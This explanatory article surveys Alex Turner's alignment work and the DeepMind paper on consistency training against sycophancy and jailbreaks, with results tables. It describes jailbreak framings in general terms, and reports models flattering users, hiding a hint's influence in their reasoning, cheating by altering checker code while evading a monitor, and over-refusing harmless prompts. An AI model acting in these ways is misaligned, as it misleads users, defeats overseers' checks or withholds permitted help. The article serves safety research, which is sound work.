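# Alex Turner's consistency training research at Google DeepMind

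## Who is Alex Turner, and what problem was the DeepMind research meant to solve?

Alex Turner is an AI alignment researcher, which means he works on getting AI systems to behave as their developers and users intend. He was a research scientist at Google DeepMind from November 2023 to June 2026. While there, he and Alex Irpan were joint first authors of *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025). The paper addresses a problem with language models, which can respond well to a plain request but badly to the same request with a distraction attached. For example, a model may agree with a mistaken opinion that the user mentions (sycophancy) or fulfil a forbidden request that the user has recast as fiction (a jailbreak). The paper treats both faults with consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to the prompt with the distraction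 as it already responds to the prompt without it.

Turner came to this work from theory. As a doctoral student, he devised an impact measure, a penalty that discourages an AI agent from changing its own ability to achieve randomly generated goals. He also proved theorems about when most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open, which formalized the worry that capable agents would tend to seek power. In 2022, he and Quintin Pope proposed shard theory, which describes a trained network or a person as a collection of motives that different situations activate, rather than as having a single fixed goal.

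At the end of 2022 Turner switched to experiments because AI was moving quickly and he wanted to have a concrete effect on it. He had also tired of arguing online, and the researcher Andrew Critch had persuaded him that people adopt a theory more readily after its author has shown them a working technique. He joined DeepMind's scalable alignment team in November 2023. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he writes that he had previously been an intern and then a postdoctoral researcher at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

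Turner left Google DeepMind on June 9, 2026, after Google signed an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. He objects in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that the agreement put no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Kanchwala reported in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (2026) that by mid-July Turner had not joined another company and had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team.

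### Team Shard and the DeepMind staff work

While working at DeepMind, Turner also mentored junior researchers through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. According to MATS's *Winter 2024*, fellows do research full time for 10 to 12 weeks, and the more promising ones can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. Turner has taken on fellows since the winter of 2023, under the name Team Shard. Alex Cloud was one of them in the summer of 2024, became co-mentor at the start of the next round, and now works at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Recruiting for the summer of 2026 in *Team Shard*, Turner and Cloud promised that each of them would meet every fellow weekly for about 45 minutes. They say other former fellows have gone to Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MATS's *Team Shard* describes Turner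 as an independent researcher "currently working on training invariants into model behavior". That description fits consistency training, so he seems to have continued this line of research after leaving DeepMind.

In the winter of 2024 one of the fellows, Andrew Mack, developed unsupervised elicitation, which brings out hidden behaviours without anyone specifying them beforehand. It searches for small changes to an early part of a network that produce the largest changes in later parts. Gradient routing, from the summer of 2024, restricts which parts of a network each piece of training data can modify, so that a capability ends up in a known place. In the winter of 2025 the team trained a new network to imitate a model that had learned to suppress an unwanted capability. Restoring that capability through further training was much harder in the new network than in the original. A study from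 the summer of 2025 examined how training on a model's outputs can also affect the reasoning it writes before them. Fellows in that round also developed recontextualization, a training method closely related to one of the two in the consistency paper.

Irpan, Turner, Mark Kurzeja, David Elson and Rohin Shah did the work for the consistency paper as Google DeepMind staff between November 2024 and September 2025. Irpan, Turner and colleagues state the affiliation in the forum post that accompanied the paper. The paper is not a Team Shard project, although Turner's name is also on Team Shard's work and the ideas overlap. As staff, the five had access to the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, and to its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing a response. Outside researchers lack this access, and one of the paper's two methods cannot work without it.

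### Steering vectors

Team Shard became known for a method of changing a language model's behaviour without retraining it. Understanding that method, and half of the consistency paper, requires a rough picture of what happens inside a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models.

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from them and adds the result back in, so each token's vector is a running total. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its values at a given layer and token position are the residual stream activations. In GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, each vector has 1,600 entries. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a prediction of the next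 token. The layers also carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so a remark at the start of a prompt can alter the activations at every position after it.

A steering vector is a vector that a researcher adds to these activations while the model runs, to shift its behaviour. Turner first tried the idea in January 2023 on a small network that searches mazes for cheese. When he subtracted a "cheese vector" from its activations, the network ignored the cheese. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to language models.

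Their recipe needs only two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The researcher pads the prompts to the same number of tokens, runs the model on each, records the activations at some chosen layer *l*, and subtracts one set from the other. Whatever the two prompts have in common should largely cancel, and the remainder should capture the difference in sentiment. The researcher then multiplies that remainder by a strength *c* and adds it to the activations of an unrelated prompt:

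$$h^{l}_{\text{steered}} = h^{l} + c\,\left(h^{l}_{+} - h^{l}_{-}\right)$$

Here $h^{l}_{+}$ and $h^{l}_{-}$ are the activations on "Love" and "Hate", and $h^{l}$ are those on the user's prompt. The addition happens at selected token positions, and the model then runs as usual from layer *l*. The researcher has to find good values of *c* and *l* by trial and error. Given "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

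Steering could have a very strong effect on what a model wrote about. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. The effect on toxicity was smaller. Turner and colleagues cut an automated toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 on Meta's OPT model, though steering also made its writing somewhat less fluent. On the newer LLaMA-3, which was less toxic to begin with, the score fell only from 0.114 to 0.108. Braun (2026) later reported that steering vectors work on average, but that their effect varies from one input to the next and is unreliable for many behaviours.

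At DeepMind, Turner and Kurzeja tested whether steering could improve Gemini's performance on benchmarks. Their main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch models repeating popular misconceptions. The simple subtraction method did not seem to work on Gemini 1.5, so they used BiDPO, which trains the steering vector instead. Adding the trained vector should make the correct answer more likely relative to an incorrect one, and subtracting it should do the reverse. A vector trained on 256 questions raised the score of the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash by 16 percentage points, compared with about 4 points from putting the same questions and answers into the prompt as worked examples.

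Then Google updated Gemini 1.5, and the advantage disappeared. The vector still raised the score from 75% to 92.6%, but the updated model was much better at learning from examples in its prompt, and prompting it with the 256 questions now reached 95%. A light form of fine-tuning did at least as well. The earlier comparison had favored steering because the older model made unusually poor use of worked examples.

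The vector had also seemed to improve performance on HaluEval, a test of whether a model can recognise made-up answers, until the researchers discovered that a data error had swapped the right and wrong labels. They also came to regard TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions as poor quality, so even the genuine gains may have come from the vector picking up simple patterns in the dataset and had little to do with truthfulness.

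Turner and Kurzeja called the result "largely negative" and ended the project. Turner added that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had been sceptical, had predicted the outcome better than he had himself. To be worth using, the steering vector had to beat prompting and fine-tuning, and it did not. The result covers only benchmark scores on one family of models, so it does not settle whether steering works in general.

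Turner's work on steering wound down in November 2024, when the consistency project began. Like steering, activation consistency training, one of the paper's two methods, operates on the residual stream. But it changes the model's weights during training, so nobody has to intervene while the model runs.

### Sycophancy, jailbreaks and stale training data

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user believes or prefers, even when the user is wrong. In an example like one Irpan and colleagues give, a user asks for the sum of 2 and 2, offers 5 as answer A and 4 as answer B, and adds, "I like answer A, but what do you think?" A sycophantic model picks A. Earlier studies they cite found that sycophancy increased as models got larger and as developers trained them to follow instructions, so it seems unlikely to go away by itself. Steering had helped only partly. In the Gemini project,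 one steering vector improved the score on one kind of sycophancy by 5% but left scores on other sycophancy tests unchanged.

A jailbreak is text that someone adds around a harmful request to get a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. As a harmless example, suppose a developer has trained a model never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. The model refuses when a user asks who the murderer is, but answers when the user tells it to play a boastful critic who never declines a question. The DeepMind study includes this kind of role-play, along with techniques that put adversarial text before or after the request or hide the request in a long list of harmless ones. One hypothesis is that jailbreaks work because safety training mostly shapes the first few tokens of a response, so an attacker who gets the model past the point where a refusal would normally begin needs to do little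 else.

The standard remedy for both faults is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT: further training on example prompts paired with the responses that the model should give. An SFT example against sycophancy could pair the question above, including the user's stated liking for A, with the response "B". Training then adjusts the model's weights to make that response more probable. In symbols, for a prompt *x* and a target response made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, it minimises

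$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta\left(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}\right)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, assigns to each token given everything before it. This quantity is small when the model finds the target response likely, whatever that response happens to be. SFT therefore teaches the contents of the dataset, good or bad, and developers often keep datasets for a long time, because new responses cost effort to produce and check.

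Irpan and colleagues object to this reuse on two grounds. One is what they call specification staleness, which occurs when the developer changes the guidelines for how the model should respond but still trains it on examples that follow the old ones. Suppose a company once wanted refusals to be long and apologetic and now wants them short and direct. Training on the old refusals pushes the new model towards the abandoned style, even though the decision to refuse may still be right. To correct this, the company has to regenerate the responses each time it changes the guidelines.

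Capability staleness can occur even when the guidelines haven't changed. If an older, weaker model wrote the target responses, a stronger model that learns to imitate them may get worse. The DeepMind researchers found an example in an existing set of sycophancy training data, whose responses came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model far less capable than Gemini 2.5 Flash. It follows almost directly from how SFT works that outdated guidelines will teach outdated behaviour, but researchers have to measure whether weaker responses do noticeable damage, and the paper's results were mixed.

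A developer could avoid both problems and still use SFT by regenerating every response with the current model under the current guidelines. One of the paper's two methods, bias-augmented consistency training, is SFT on data of this kind. It pairs a request by itself, called the clean prompt, with a wrapped prompt, which is the same request with a sycophancy cue or jailbreak text added. The training data is easy to produce because the model's own response to the clean prompt serves as the target for the wrapped one. The model that picks 5 to please a user would have picked 4 if the user had just asked, and the model that names the murderer had declined a moment earlier. If the developer later changes how the model responds to clean prompts, the targets change too.

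Irpan and colleagues suggest more generally that alignment may sometimes be a matter of "saying the same thing across situations", and that some alignment problems are better understood as failures of consistency than as failures to know the best response. This applies only to some problems because if a model gets a sum wrong when asked plainly, consistency training would teach it to give the wrong answer more dependably. Somebody also has to decide which cues the model should ignore. For example, it should ignore a user's opinion when working out a sum, but not a user's dislike of coriander when suggesting a recipe. That choice is fairly easy for sycophancy on factual questions and for jailbreaks, and in many such cases the model already answers well when asked plainly.

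## How does consistency training work, and how close is it to Team Shard's methods?

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains a model on its own responses. Irpan and colleagues illustrate it in their forum post with the clean prompt "What is 2+2?" The researcher runs the current model on that prompt and keeps its response, "4". The researcher then adds a cue to make the wrapped prompt, "A math expert usually answers 5. What is 2+2?", and trains the model with the ordinary SFT loss, using the wrapped prompt as the input *x* and the clean response "4" as the target *y*. Training lasts one epoch, so the model sees each pair once.

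Irpan and colleagues count this as consistency training only if the model that learns from the responses also wrote them. They sampled all the responses before training began, so the targets reflect the initial model's behavior and stay fixed as its weights change. For jailbreaks, they kept only the requests that the model refused when clean but fulfilled when wrapped. This filter keeps BCT from training the model to give wrapped requests the harmful responses it already gives to clean ones.

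### The origin of BCT

The general idea is older than BCT. In 2020, Xie and colleagues trained networks to make the same prediction for an unlabelled example and an altered copy of it, and computer-vision researchers did something similar with rotated images. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models and gave BCT its name.

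Their concern was chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. Developers would like to read this reasoning to learn why the model chose its answer. But when a prompt hints at an answer, the model often writes a plausible argument for that answer without mentioning the hint. In one example, GPT-3.5-Turbo reasoned that oil spills usually leave plants with fewer nutrients, then argued the opposite once the prompt favoured the other option. If a model reasons the same way with and without the hint, the hint can no longer be a hidden cause of its answer.

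Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 pairs in which the user suggests an answer, along with 10,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. They then measured how much more often the model picked a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it than when there was no cue. On question sets held out of training, this excess fell from 23% to 3%, a reduction of 86%. Across eight other kinds of bias absent from the training data, it fell from 43% to 27% on average, a reduction of 37%. In a control model trained on its own responses to prompts without cues, the excess fell by 28% and 12% respectively. So some of the benefit came from further training on the model's own writing, but most came from the pairing.

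The gains did not extend to every kind of inconsistency. The trained model still gave different answers to different phrasings of the same question and was no more consistent than the control. It also barely improved on positional bias, where the order of the options affects the choice. BCT cannot target that bias directly because the options have to appear in some order, so there is no clean prompt.

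Chua and colleagues made each cue suggest a random answer, so the user was sometimes right. They wanted the model's reasoning to be unrelated to the cue, and a model trained only on mistaken users might learn to reject whatever the user suggests. Irpan and colleagues at DeepMind reused the dataset, but they describe the users in their training prompts as preferring an incorrect answer, and they measured sycophancy only on wrong suggestions. A low sycophancy score could therefore mean either that the model ignores the user's opinion or that it has learned to distrust it.

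### Activation patching

Irpan and colleagues introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which tries to make the model's internal activations match instead of its responses. They first used activation patching to test, without any training, whether matching activations would reduce sycophancy. They recorded the model's residual stream activations on the clean prompt, then ran it on the wrapped prompt and overwrote its activations with the recorded ones. They stopped patching at the end of the prompt and let the model write its response normally.

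Irpan and colleagues tested patching on Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight Google model, with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Without patching, the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 49% of the time. Patching a single intermediate layer, layer 20, raised this to 65%, and patching all layers raised it to 86%. They concluded that a training method should match activations at every layer, because a cue blocked at one layer can still influence the response through others.

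The 86% is probably close to the best possible score. The unmodified model gets 61% of MMLU questions right when nobody suggests an answer. If its errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, it picks each one 13% of the time and avoids it 87% of the time. On that estimate, patching removed nearly all of the sycophancy, and most of the remaining 14% was ordinary error.

How strongly this result supports ACT depends on which tokens the researchers patched, and their accounts differ. In the body of the paper, they write that they padded the front of the shorter prompt to align the endings, then patched every token position. In the paper's diagram and the forum post, they patch only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. Overwriting every position is almost the same as running the clean prompt, so we would expect a score close to the clean one. Overwriting only the shared ending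 leaves the cue in place, and the model can still use it while writing its response. Success there would be better evidence for ACT, which also works only on the shared ending. Irpan and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining errors arose because the model attended to the cue after patching stopped. That explanation fits patching only the shared ending better, but it doesn't settle which tokens they patched.

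### The ACT loss

Patching is no use in a deployed product, because it requires the clean prompt and nobody can reliably strip an unknown jailbreak out of a user's message. ACT instead trains the model to produce something like the patched activations by itself. For each pair of prompts, training minimises

$$\ell(p_{\text{wrapped}}, p_{\text{clean}} \mid \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\| h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - \mathrm{sg}\left(h_{\theta_{\text{init}},t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\right)\right\|^2\right]$$

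Here $h_{\theta,t,l}(p)$ is the residual stream vector at token position *t* and layer *l* when a model with weights $\theta$ processes the prompt *p*. The first term comes from the model in training and the second from the initial model, whose weights are $\theta_{\text{init}}$. The double bars and the square give the squared distance between the two vectors, and $\mathbb{E}_{t,l}$ is a plain average over all layers and matching token positions. The formula doesn't include a response, so ACT trains on prompts alone.

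The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, which treats the expression in brackets as a constant. Without a fixed target, training could reduce the distance by moving the clean activations towards the wrapped ones, which would teach the model to respond to plain questions as if someone had tried to sway it. The target would stay fixed even without the stop-gradient because it is computed with the initial weights, but the notation makes this explicit.

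As a small example, suppose a model has one layer and two-dimensional activations, and the two prompts share their last two tokens. On the clean prompt the activations at those tokens are (1, 2) and (3, 1). On the wrapped prompt, the cue has shifted them to (1, 4) and (2, 1). The loss is

$$\frac{\|(1,4)-(1,2)\|^2+\|(2,1)-(3,1)\|^2}{2}=\frac{4+1}{2}=2.5$$

Training pushes the second number of the first vector down from 4 towards 2, and the first number of the second vector up from 2 towards 3. If both vectors move halfway, to (1, 3) and (2.5, 1), the loss falls to (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. The cue's tokens add nothing to the loss because they have no counterpart in the clean prompt.

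Irpan and colleagues began by matching all token positions, but training became unstable. They then restricted the loss to the longest matching suffix, which is the longest run of tokens that ends both prompts. When the cue comes first, as in the sum about 2 and 2, the suffix contains the whole question. In all their runs, they trained only the attention blocks, the parts of the network that carry information from one token to another. ACT therefore has to work mostly by changing what information passes from the cue to the question's tokens.

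The restriction is a problem when jailbreaks add text after the request. The two prompts then end differently, and the matching suffix may shrink to a single token, the marker that ends every prompt. ACT still reduced the success of such jailbreaks, possibly because the model predicts the first token of its response from that last position, so even a single match affects the point where a refusal would begin. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces two related methods that avoid the restriction by using character positions to line up the shared text wherever it occurs.

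Irpan and colleagues weighted the ACT loss by 0.0001 and the BCT loss by 1. They found that this ACT weight worked well for models of different sizes and that even small gradients from activations could change behaviour a great deal. When ACT is the only loss, the weight probably matters less than it appears to, because they used AdamW, an optimizer that divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients and so largely cancels a constant factor. The weight has more effect when ACT and BCT are used in the same training run, because it sets the balance between them.

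The two losses affect the model differently. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy with BCT, the distance between its activations on clean and wrapped prompts increased. BCT constrains only the response, and a network can produce the same response through quite different activations. When they trained the model with ACT, the BCT loss hardly changed. Gautam and colleagues also found that ACT and their two methods all act through one shared pathway in the residual stream, while BCT shifts the activations in a different direction.

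### Recontextualization and inoculation prompting

The clearest link between the DeepMind paper and Team Shard is Irpan and colleagues' statement that BCT "can be understood as a kind of" recontextualization, the method that Turner's MATS fellows developed in the summer of 2025. Ariana Azarbal and eight colleagues, including Turner and Cloud, presented it in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2025). Specification gaming means scoring well on a training signal in a way its designers did not intend, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem.

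*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) describes recontextualization as generating answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour and training on them under prompts that permit it. For instance, a developer might tell a model to "Solve the general problem, not just the tests" and save the program it writes. The developer would then train the model on that program as if the instruction had been "You only need to pass the tests". The model would learn to solve the general problem even when the prompt permits it to do less.

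Like recontextualization, BCT samples a response under one prompt and trains on it under a worse one. But BCT samples under a neutral prompt, so it can only spread the model's default behaviour. Recontextualization samples under a prompt that asks for good behaviour, which should help when the model behaves poorly by default but better when asked. The training prompts also differ. Many jailbreaks demand bad behaviour, so BCT on jailbreaks closely matches recontextualization. The match is looser for sycophancy, because a user who says "I like answer A" has not asked for a wrong answer. BCT did not develop from recontextualization, since Chua and colleagues published it more than a year before the fellows began. Irpan and colleagues are pointing out a similarity after the fact.

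*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes a third method that is easy to confuse with these two. The method trains a model on responses that contain the bad behaviour, under prompts that explicitly request it. The model then tends to associate the behaviour with the request, and shows less of it without the request. Four of the nine people who wrote the recontextualization paper also worked on this one, though Turner did not.

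| Method | Where the training responses come from | Prompt during training |
|---|---|---|
| BCT | The model, on the clean prompt | The same request with a cue or jailbreak |
| Recontextualization | The model, on a prompt that discourages misbehaviour | A prompt that permits misbehaviour |
| Inoculation prompting | A dataset that contains the misbehaviour | A prompt that asks for the misbehaviour |

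In their sycophancy experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on maths problems where the user's proposed solution was always correct. The model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

Inoculation leaves the model able to misbehave on request, whereas BCT and recontextualization train it to resist such requests. Africa and Holmes measured this weakness in a refined version of inoculation. They trained models on harmful advice, then tested them with the training instruction in the user's message. In the settings where the test was informative, 12 to 32% of the answers were misaligned. Wichers and colleagues also mention a plan for reinforcement learning, in which the model would respond to an ordinary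 prompt and then be trained on that response under a prompt requesting misbehaviour. This plan resembles recontextualization, and resembles BCT even more because the first prompt is neutral.

### Steering and gradient routing

ACT also resembles steering, Team Shard's best-known method, and the resemblance is partly mathematical. Suppose a researcher makes a steering vector by subtracting the wrapped prompt's activations from the clean prompt's, and adds it back to the wrapped prompt at the same layer and token with a strength of 1:

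$$h_{\text{wrapped}} + 1\cdot\left(h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{wrapped}}\right) = h_{\text{clean}}$$

The result is activation patching, which is steering with a separate vector for every prompt, layer and token. ACT trains the weights to make this vector as small as possible.

In practice, ACT differs a good deal from activation steering. A steering vector such as "Love" minus "Hate" is the same for every prompt, whereas ACT trains the model on many pairs of prompts, and the correction the model learns can vary with the input. ACT needs no added vector at run time, but it requires a training run and makes a lasting change to the weights, while a researcher can remove a steering vector at any time.

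ACT may have grown out of Turner's steering work, but this is an inference. He is an author of both, the consistency project began as his steering work ended, and both use the residual stream. Irpan and colleagues name other influences: representation fine-tuning, which trains small edits to a model's activations, and latent adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand harmful disturbances to its activations. They cite none of Turner's steering papers. BCT has even weaker connections to Turner's circle. MATS paid for part of the work by Chua and colleagues, who cite a steering paper Turner co-wrote as another way to reduce sycophancy.

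Gradient routing, which controls which parts of a network learn from which data, has less in common with consistency training. Turner and Cloud returned to it with several MATS researchers in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which lists Turner's affiliation as FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation. They add two sets of new neurons to a model before reinforcement learning. When an automatic monitor flags a response as cheating, only one of the sets learns from it, and the researchers delete that set after training.

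Ward and colleagues tested this on number puzzles in which the model also returned the code that checked its solution, so it could cheat by altering that code. The monitor could detect only one form of cheating. When the researchers penalised the responses it flagged, the model gave up that form and used another in about 26% of its attempts. Gradient routing reduced all kinds of cheating to nearly zero. Inoculation prompting and a form of steering applied only during training reduced cheating without eliminating it. The researchers did not test BCT or ACT, which would need a removable cue that triggers the cheating, whereas the opportunity to cheat was part of the task itself in these puzzles.

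## How well did it work on Gemma and Gemini models?

Irpan and colleagues trained five Google models with BCT and ACT. Both methods made the open-weight Gemma models much less sycophantic. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT reduced sycophancy a little and ACT hardly at all. BCT was far better than ACT at stopping jailbreaks, but it made Gemini refuse many harmless requests.

The Gemma models were Gemma 2 at 2 billion and 27 billion parameters and Gemma 3 at 4 billion and 27 billion. The Gemini model was the 20 May 2025 version, with thinking mode switched off.

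The researchers compared BCT and ACT with two other kinds of training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) shows a model two responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Here the preferred response was the model's own response to the clean prompt, and the rejected one was its response to the wrapped prompt. DPO therefore has the same target as BCT but also pushes the model away from the rejected response.

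The other baseline was SFT on stale data, which pairs the wrapped prompts with responses from an older model. For sycophancy, the researchers used GPT-3.5-Turbo responses that Chua and colleagues had generated. For jailbreaks, they used responses from the previous generation of the same model family, with Gemma 2 supplying them for Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They did not run the stale jailbreak baseline on Gemma 2. They also tried a method that trains only on the bad responses, but dropped it when they could not get it to work well.

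For each method they tried several learning rates and kept the run with the best combination of safety *s* and helpfulness *h* on validation data. They combined the two with a harmonic mean:

$$F = \frac{2sh}{s+h}$$

A harmonic mean is low whenever either number is low. A model that refuses everything has perfect safety and no helpfulness, so its harmonic mean is 0, whereas its ordinary average would be 50%.

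### Sycophancy

The training questions came from ARC and OpenBookQA, which cover school science, and from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The researchers then tested each model on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam from the patching experiment, once with a user suggesting a wrong answer and once unmodified to measure accuracy. The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong suggestion.

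| Model | Original | ACT | BCT | DPO | Stale SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 72.0% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 71.9% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 66.1% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 72.5% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 73.0% | 81.4% |

Every Gemma model gained about 10 to 15 percentage points with either ACT or BCT. Accuracy on the unmodified exam mostly held steady or rose. On Gemma 3 27B, it rose from 81.4% to 83.3% with ACT and to 82.3% with BCT. This rise with ACT is surprising because ACT never trains on a response. Irpan and colleagues suggest that learning to ignore irrelevant remarks may help a model attend to relevant ones, or that ACT gets the model used to multiple-choice questions.

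Both kinds of consistency training left a good deal of sycophancy, though. The original Gemma 3 27B gets 18.6% of the questions wrong, so by the same estimate as for the patching experiment, it would pick any given wrong option about 6% of the time without a hint. When the user suggested a wrong option, it picked that option 32% of the time, which is 26 points more. After either kind of training, the difference was still about 14 points. ACT also fell well short of the patching it imitates. On Gemma 2 2B, avoidance reached 64% with ACT, compared with 86% when every layer was patched.

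Irpan and colleagues conclude that ACT and BCT "perform equivalently in sycophancy". The Gemma results support this, but the Gemini results do not. ACT raised Gemini's avoidance of sycophancy by only 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error, and lowered its accuracy from 90.3% to 87.8%. ACT also lowered the researchers' own combined score for Gemini from 0.881 to 0.872, while BCT raised it to 0.892. Gemini started out much less sycophantic than Gemma, which left less room for either method to improve it. Even on Gemma, the equivalence may depend on the training set-up, since Gautam and colleagues later found that ACT removed nearly all the sycophancy from Gemma 3 while BCT removed much less.

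The stale data hurt Gemini the most, lowering its accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%. Gemini also avoided the user's option less often, probably because it was making more mistakes of every kind. A model that gets a third of the questions wrong will pick the user's option about 11% of the time by chance, and after accounting for that, Gemini was no more swayed by users than before.

This is the paper's best evidence that responses from a weaker model can degrade a stronger one, but weakness may not have been the only cause. Gemma 2 27B lost no accuracy from the same data, while Gemma 2 2B lost 8 points, even though GPT-3.5-Turbo was probably more capable than the 2B model. The style or format of the responses may also matter, but Irpan and colleagues leave that question open.

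DPO was equally uneven. It was the best method on Gemma 2 2B and the worst on Gemini, where avoidance dropped by 13 points.

### Jailbreaks

For jailbreaks, the researchers took harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and wrapped each one in several ways. The filtering described earlier left between 830 and 1,330 training examples, depending on how readily the original model refused.

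They measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of jailbroken harmful requests that a model fulfils, on two test sets. *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) provided unambiguously harmful questions for the first, such as questions about making chemical or biological weapons. Adding jailbreaks to these questions gave 1,068 prompts. The second set contained 2,040 human-labelled jailbreak attempts from WildguardTest. Some of the test jailbreaks were of kinds used in training, and others were new.

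BCT cut Gemini's attack success rate on ClearHarm from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT cut it only to 52.2%. On WildguardTest, the rate fell from 47.2% to 8.4% with BCT and to 24.0% with ACT. ACT did much better on the older Gemma 2 27B, cutting the ClearHarm rate from 71.3% to 13.5%, though BCT cut it to 3.5%. BCT was weaker on Gemma 3 4B, which still fulfilled 33.7% of the ClearHarm requests.

Gemini also tended to refuse flatly after BCT, whereas after ACT it gave more explanation and more often played along with a role-play without giving any useful information. Irpan and colleagues think BCT may make responses less varied because it trains the model towards particular words.

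### Over-refusal

A model can achieve a low ASR by refusing everything, so the researchers also measured over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it looks harmful. They used 86 prompts from *XSTest* (2023), a set of short questions with alarming wording, such as how to "kill a Python process" (stop a computer program). They also used 105 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak that resemble jailbreaks.

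After BCT, Gemini answered 73.1% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, down from 98.1%. After ACT, it answered 95.2%. On *XSTest*, the rate fell from 89.5% to 77.9% with BCT and to 81.4% with ACT. In their forum post, Irpan and colleagues write that ACT had "virtually no negative impact on benign refusals". That fits Gemma 3 better than Gemini, since both Gemma 3 models answered every harmless WildJailbreak prompt after ACT. But Gemini's drop on *XSTest* after ACT was only seven prompts, so it could be due to chance.

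The next table averages each pair of tests for Gemini. For BCT, the average ASR is (2.9 + 8.4)/2, or about 5.7%. The last column applies the researchers' harmonic mean to these averages, where safety is the share of harmful requests the model did not fulfil.

| Training on Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average ASR | Harmless prompts answered | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 93.8% | 58.5 |
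| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% | 72.8 |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% | 83.9 |
| DPO | 5.8% | 73.8% | 82.7 |
| Stale SFT | 12.6% | 85.1% | 86.2 |

Stale SFT comes out slightly ahead of BCT. It let through about twice as many jailbreaks, but the model still answered many more harmless prompts. By the same calculation, stale SFT also scores higher on Gemma 3 4B, 86 to 80, mainly because it cut the ClearHarm rate to 3.9%. On Gemma 3 27B, BCT scores higher, 88 to 82, because the model answered only 69.9% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts after stale SFT. Fresh data therefore had no consistent advantage against jailbreaks.

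Irpan and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 2 were not outdated enough for their responses to do harm. These models' refusal habits may matter more than their ability. The original Gemma 2 models answered 70 to 74% of the *XSTest* prompts, while the original Gemma 3 models answered about 90%, so Gemma 2's responses may have passed on some of its greater caution.

Fresh data did look better on general knowledge. After jailbreak training, all three models the researchers compared scored 0.5 to 1.6 points lower on MMLU with stale data than with BCT. But BCT may itself have lowered Gemini's score. Gemini scored 85.4% on MMLU after jailbreak training with BCT, while the original model scored 90.3% in the sycophancy experiments. If the researchers ran the exam the same way both times, Gemini lost about 5 points. The Gemma 3 models show no such loss.

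The over-refusal figures are less precise than the safety figures because they come from only 191 prompts. For Gemini trained with BCT, the 95% confidence interval on harmless WildJailbreak prompts runs from 64.4% to 81.7%, and the interval for stale SFT starts at 80.8%. The drop from 98.1% is too large to be due to chance, but stale SFT's small lead over BCT in the combined score could be. These prompts are also designed to look harmful, so Gemini would refuse far fewer ordinary requests than these rates imply.

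An AI judge, a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided whether each response was a refusal. The researchers labelled a sample themselves and agreed with the judge on 91% of 80 responses to harmful requests and 79% of 104 responses to harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was likely higher, because they had picked cases where it rated two similar models differently, which are probably harder than average. It was still less reliable on over-refusal, where the samples were also smallest.

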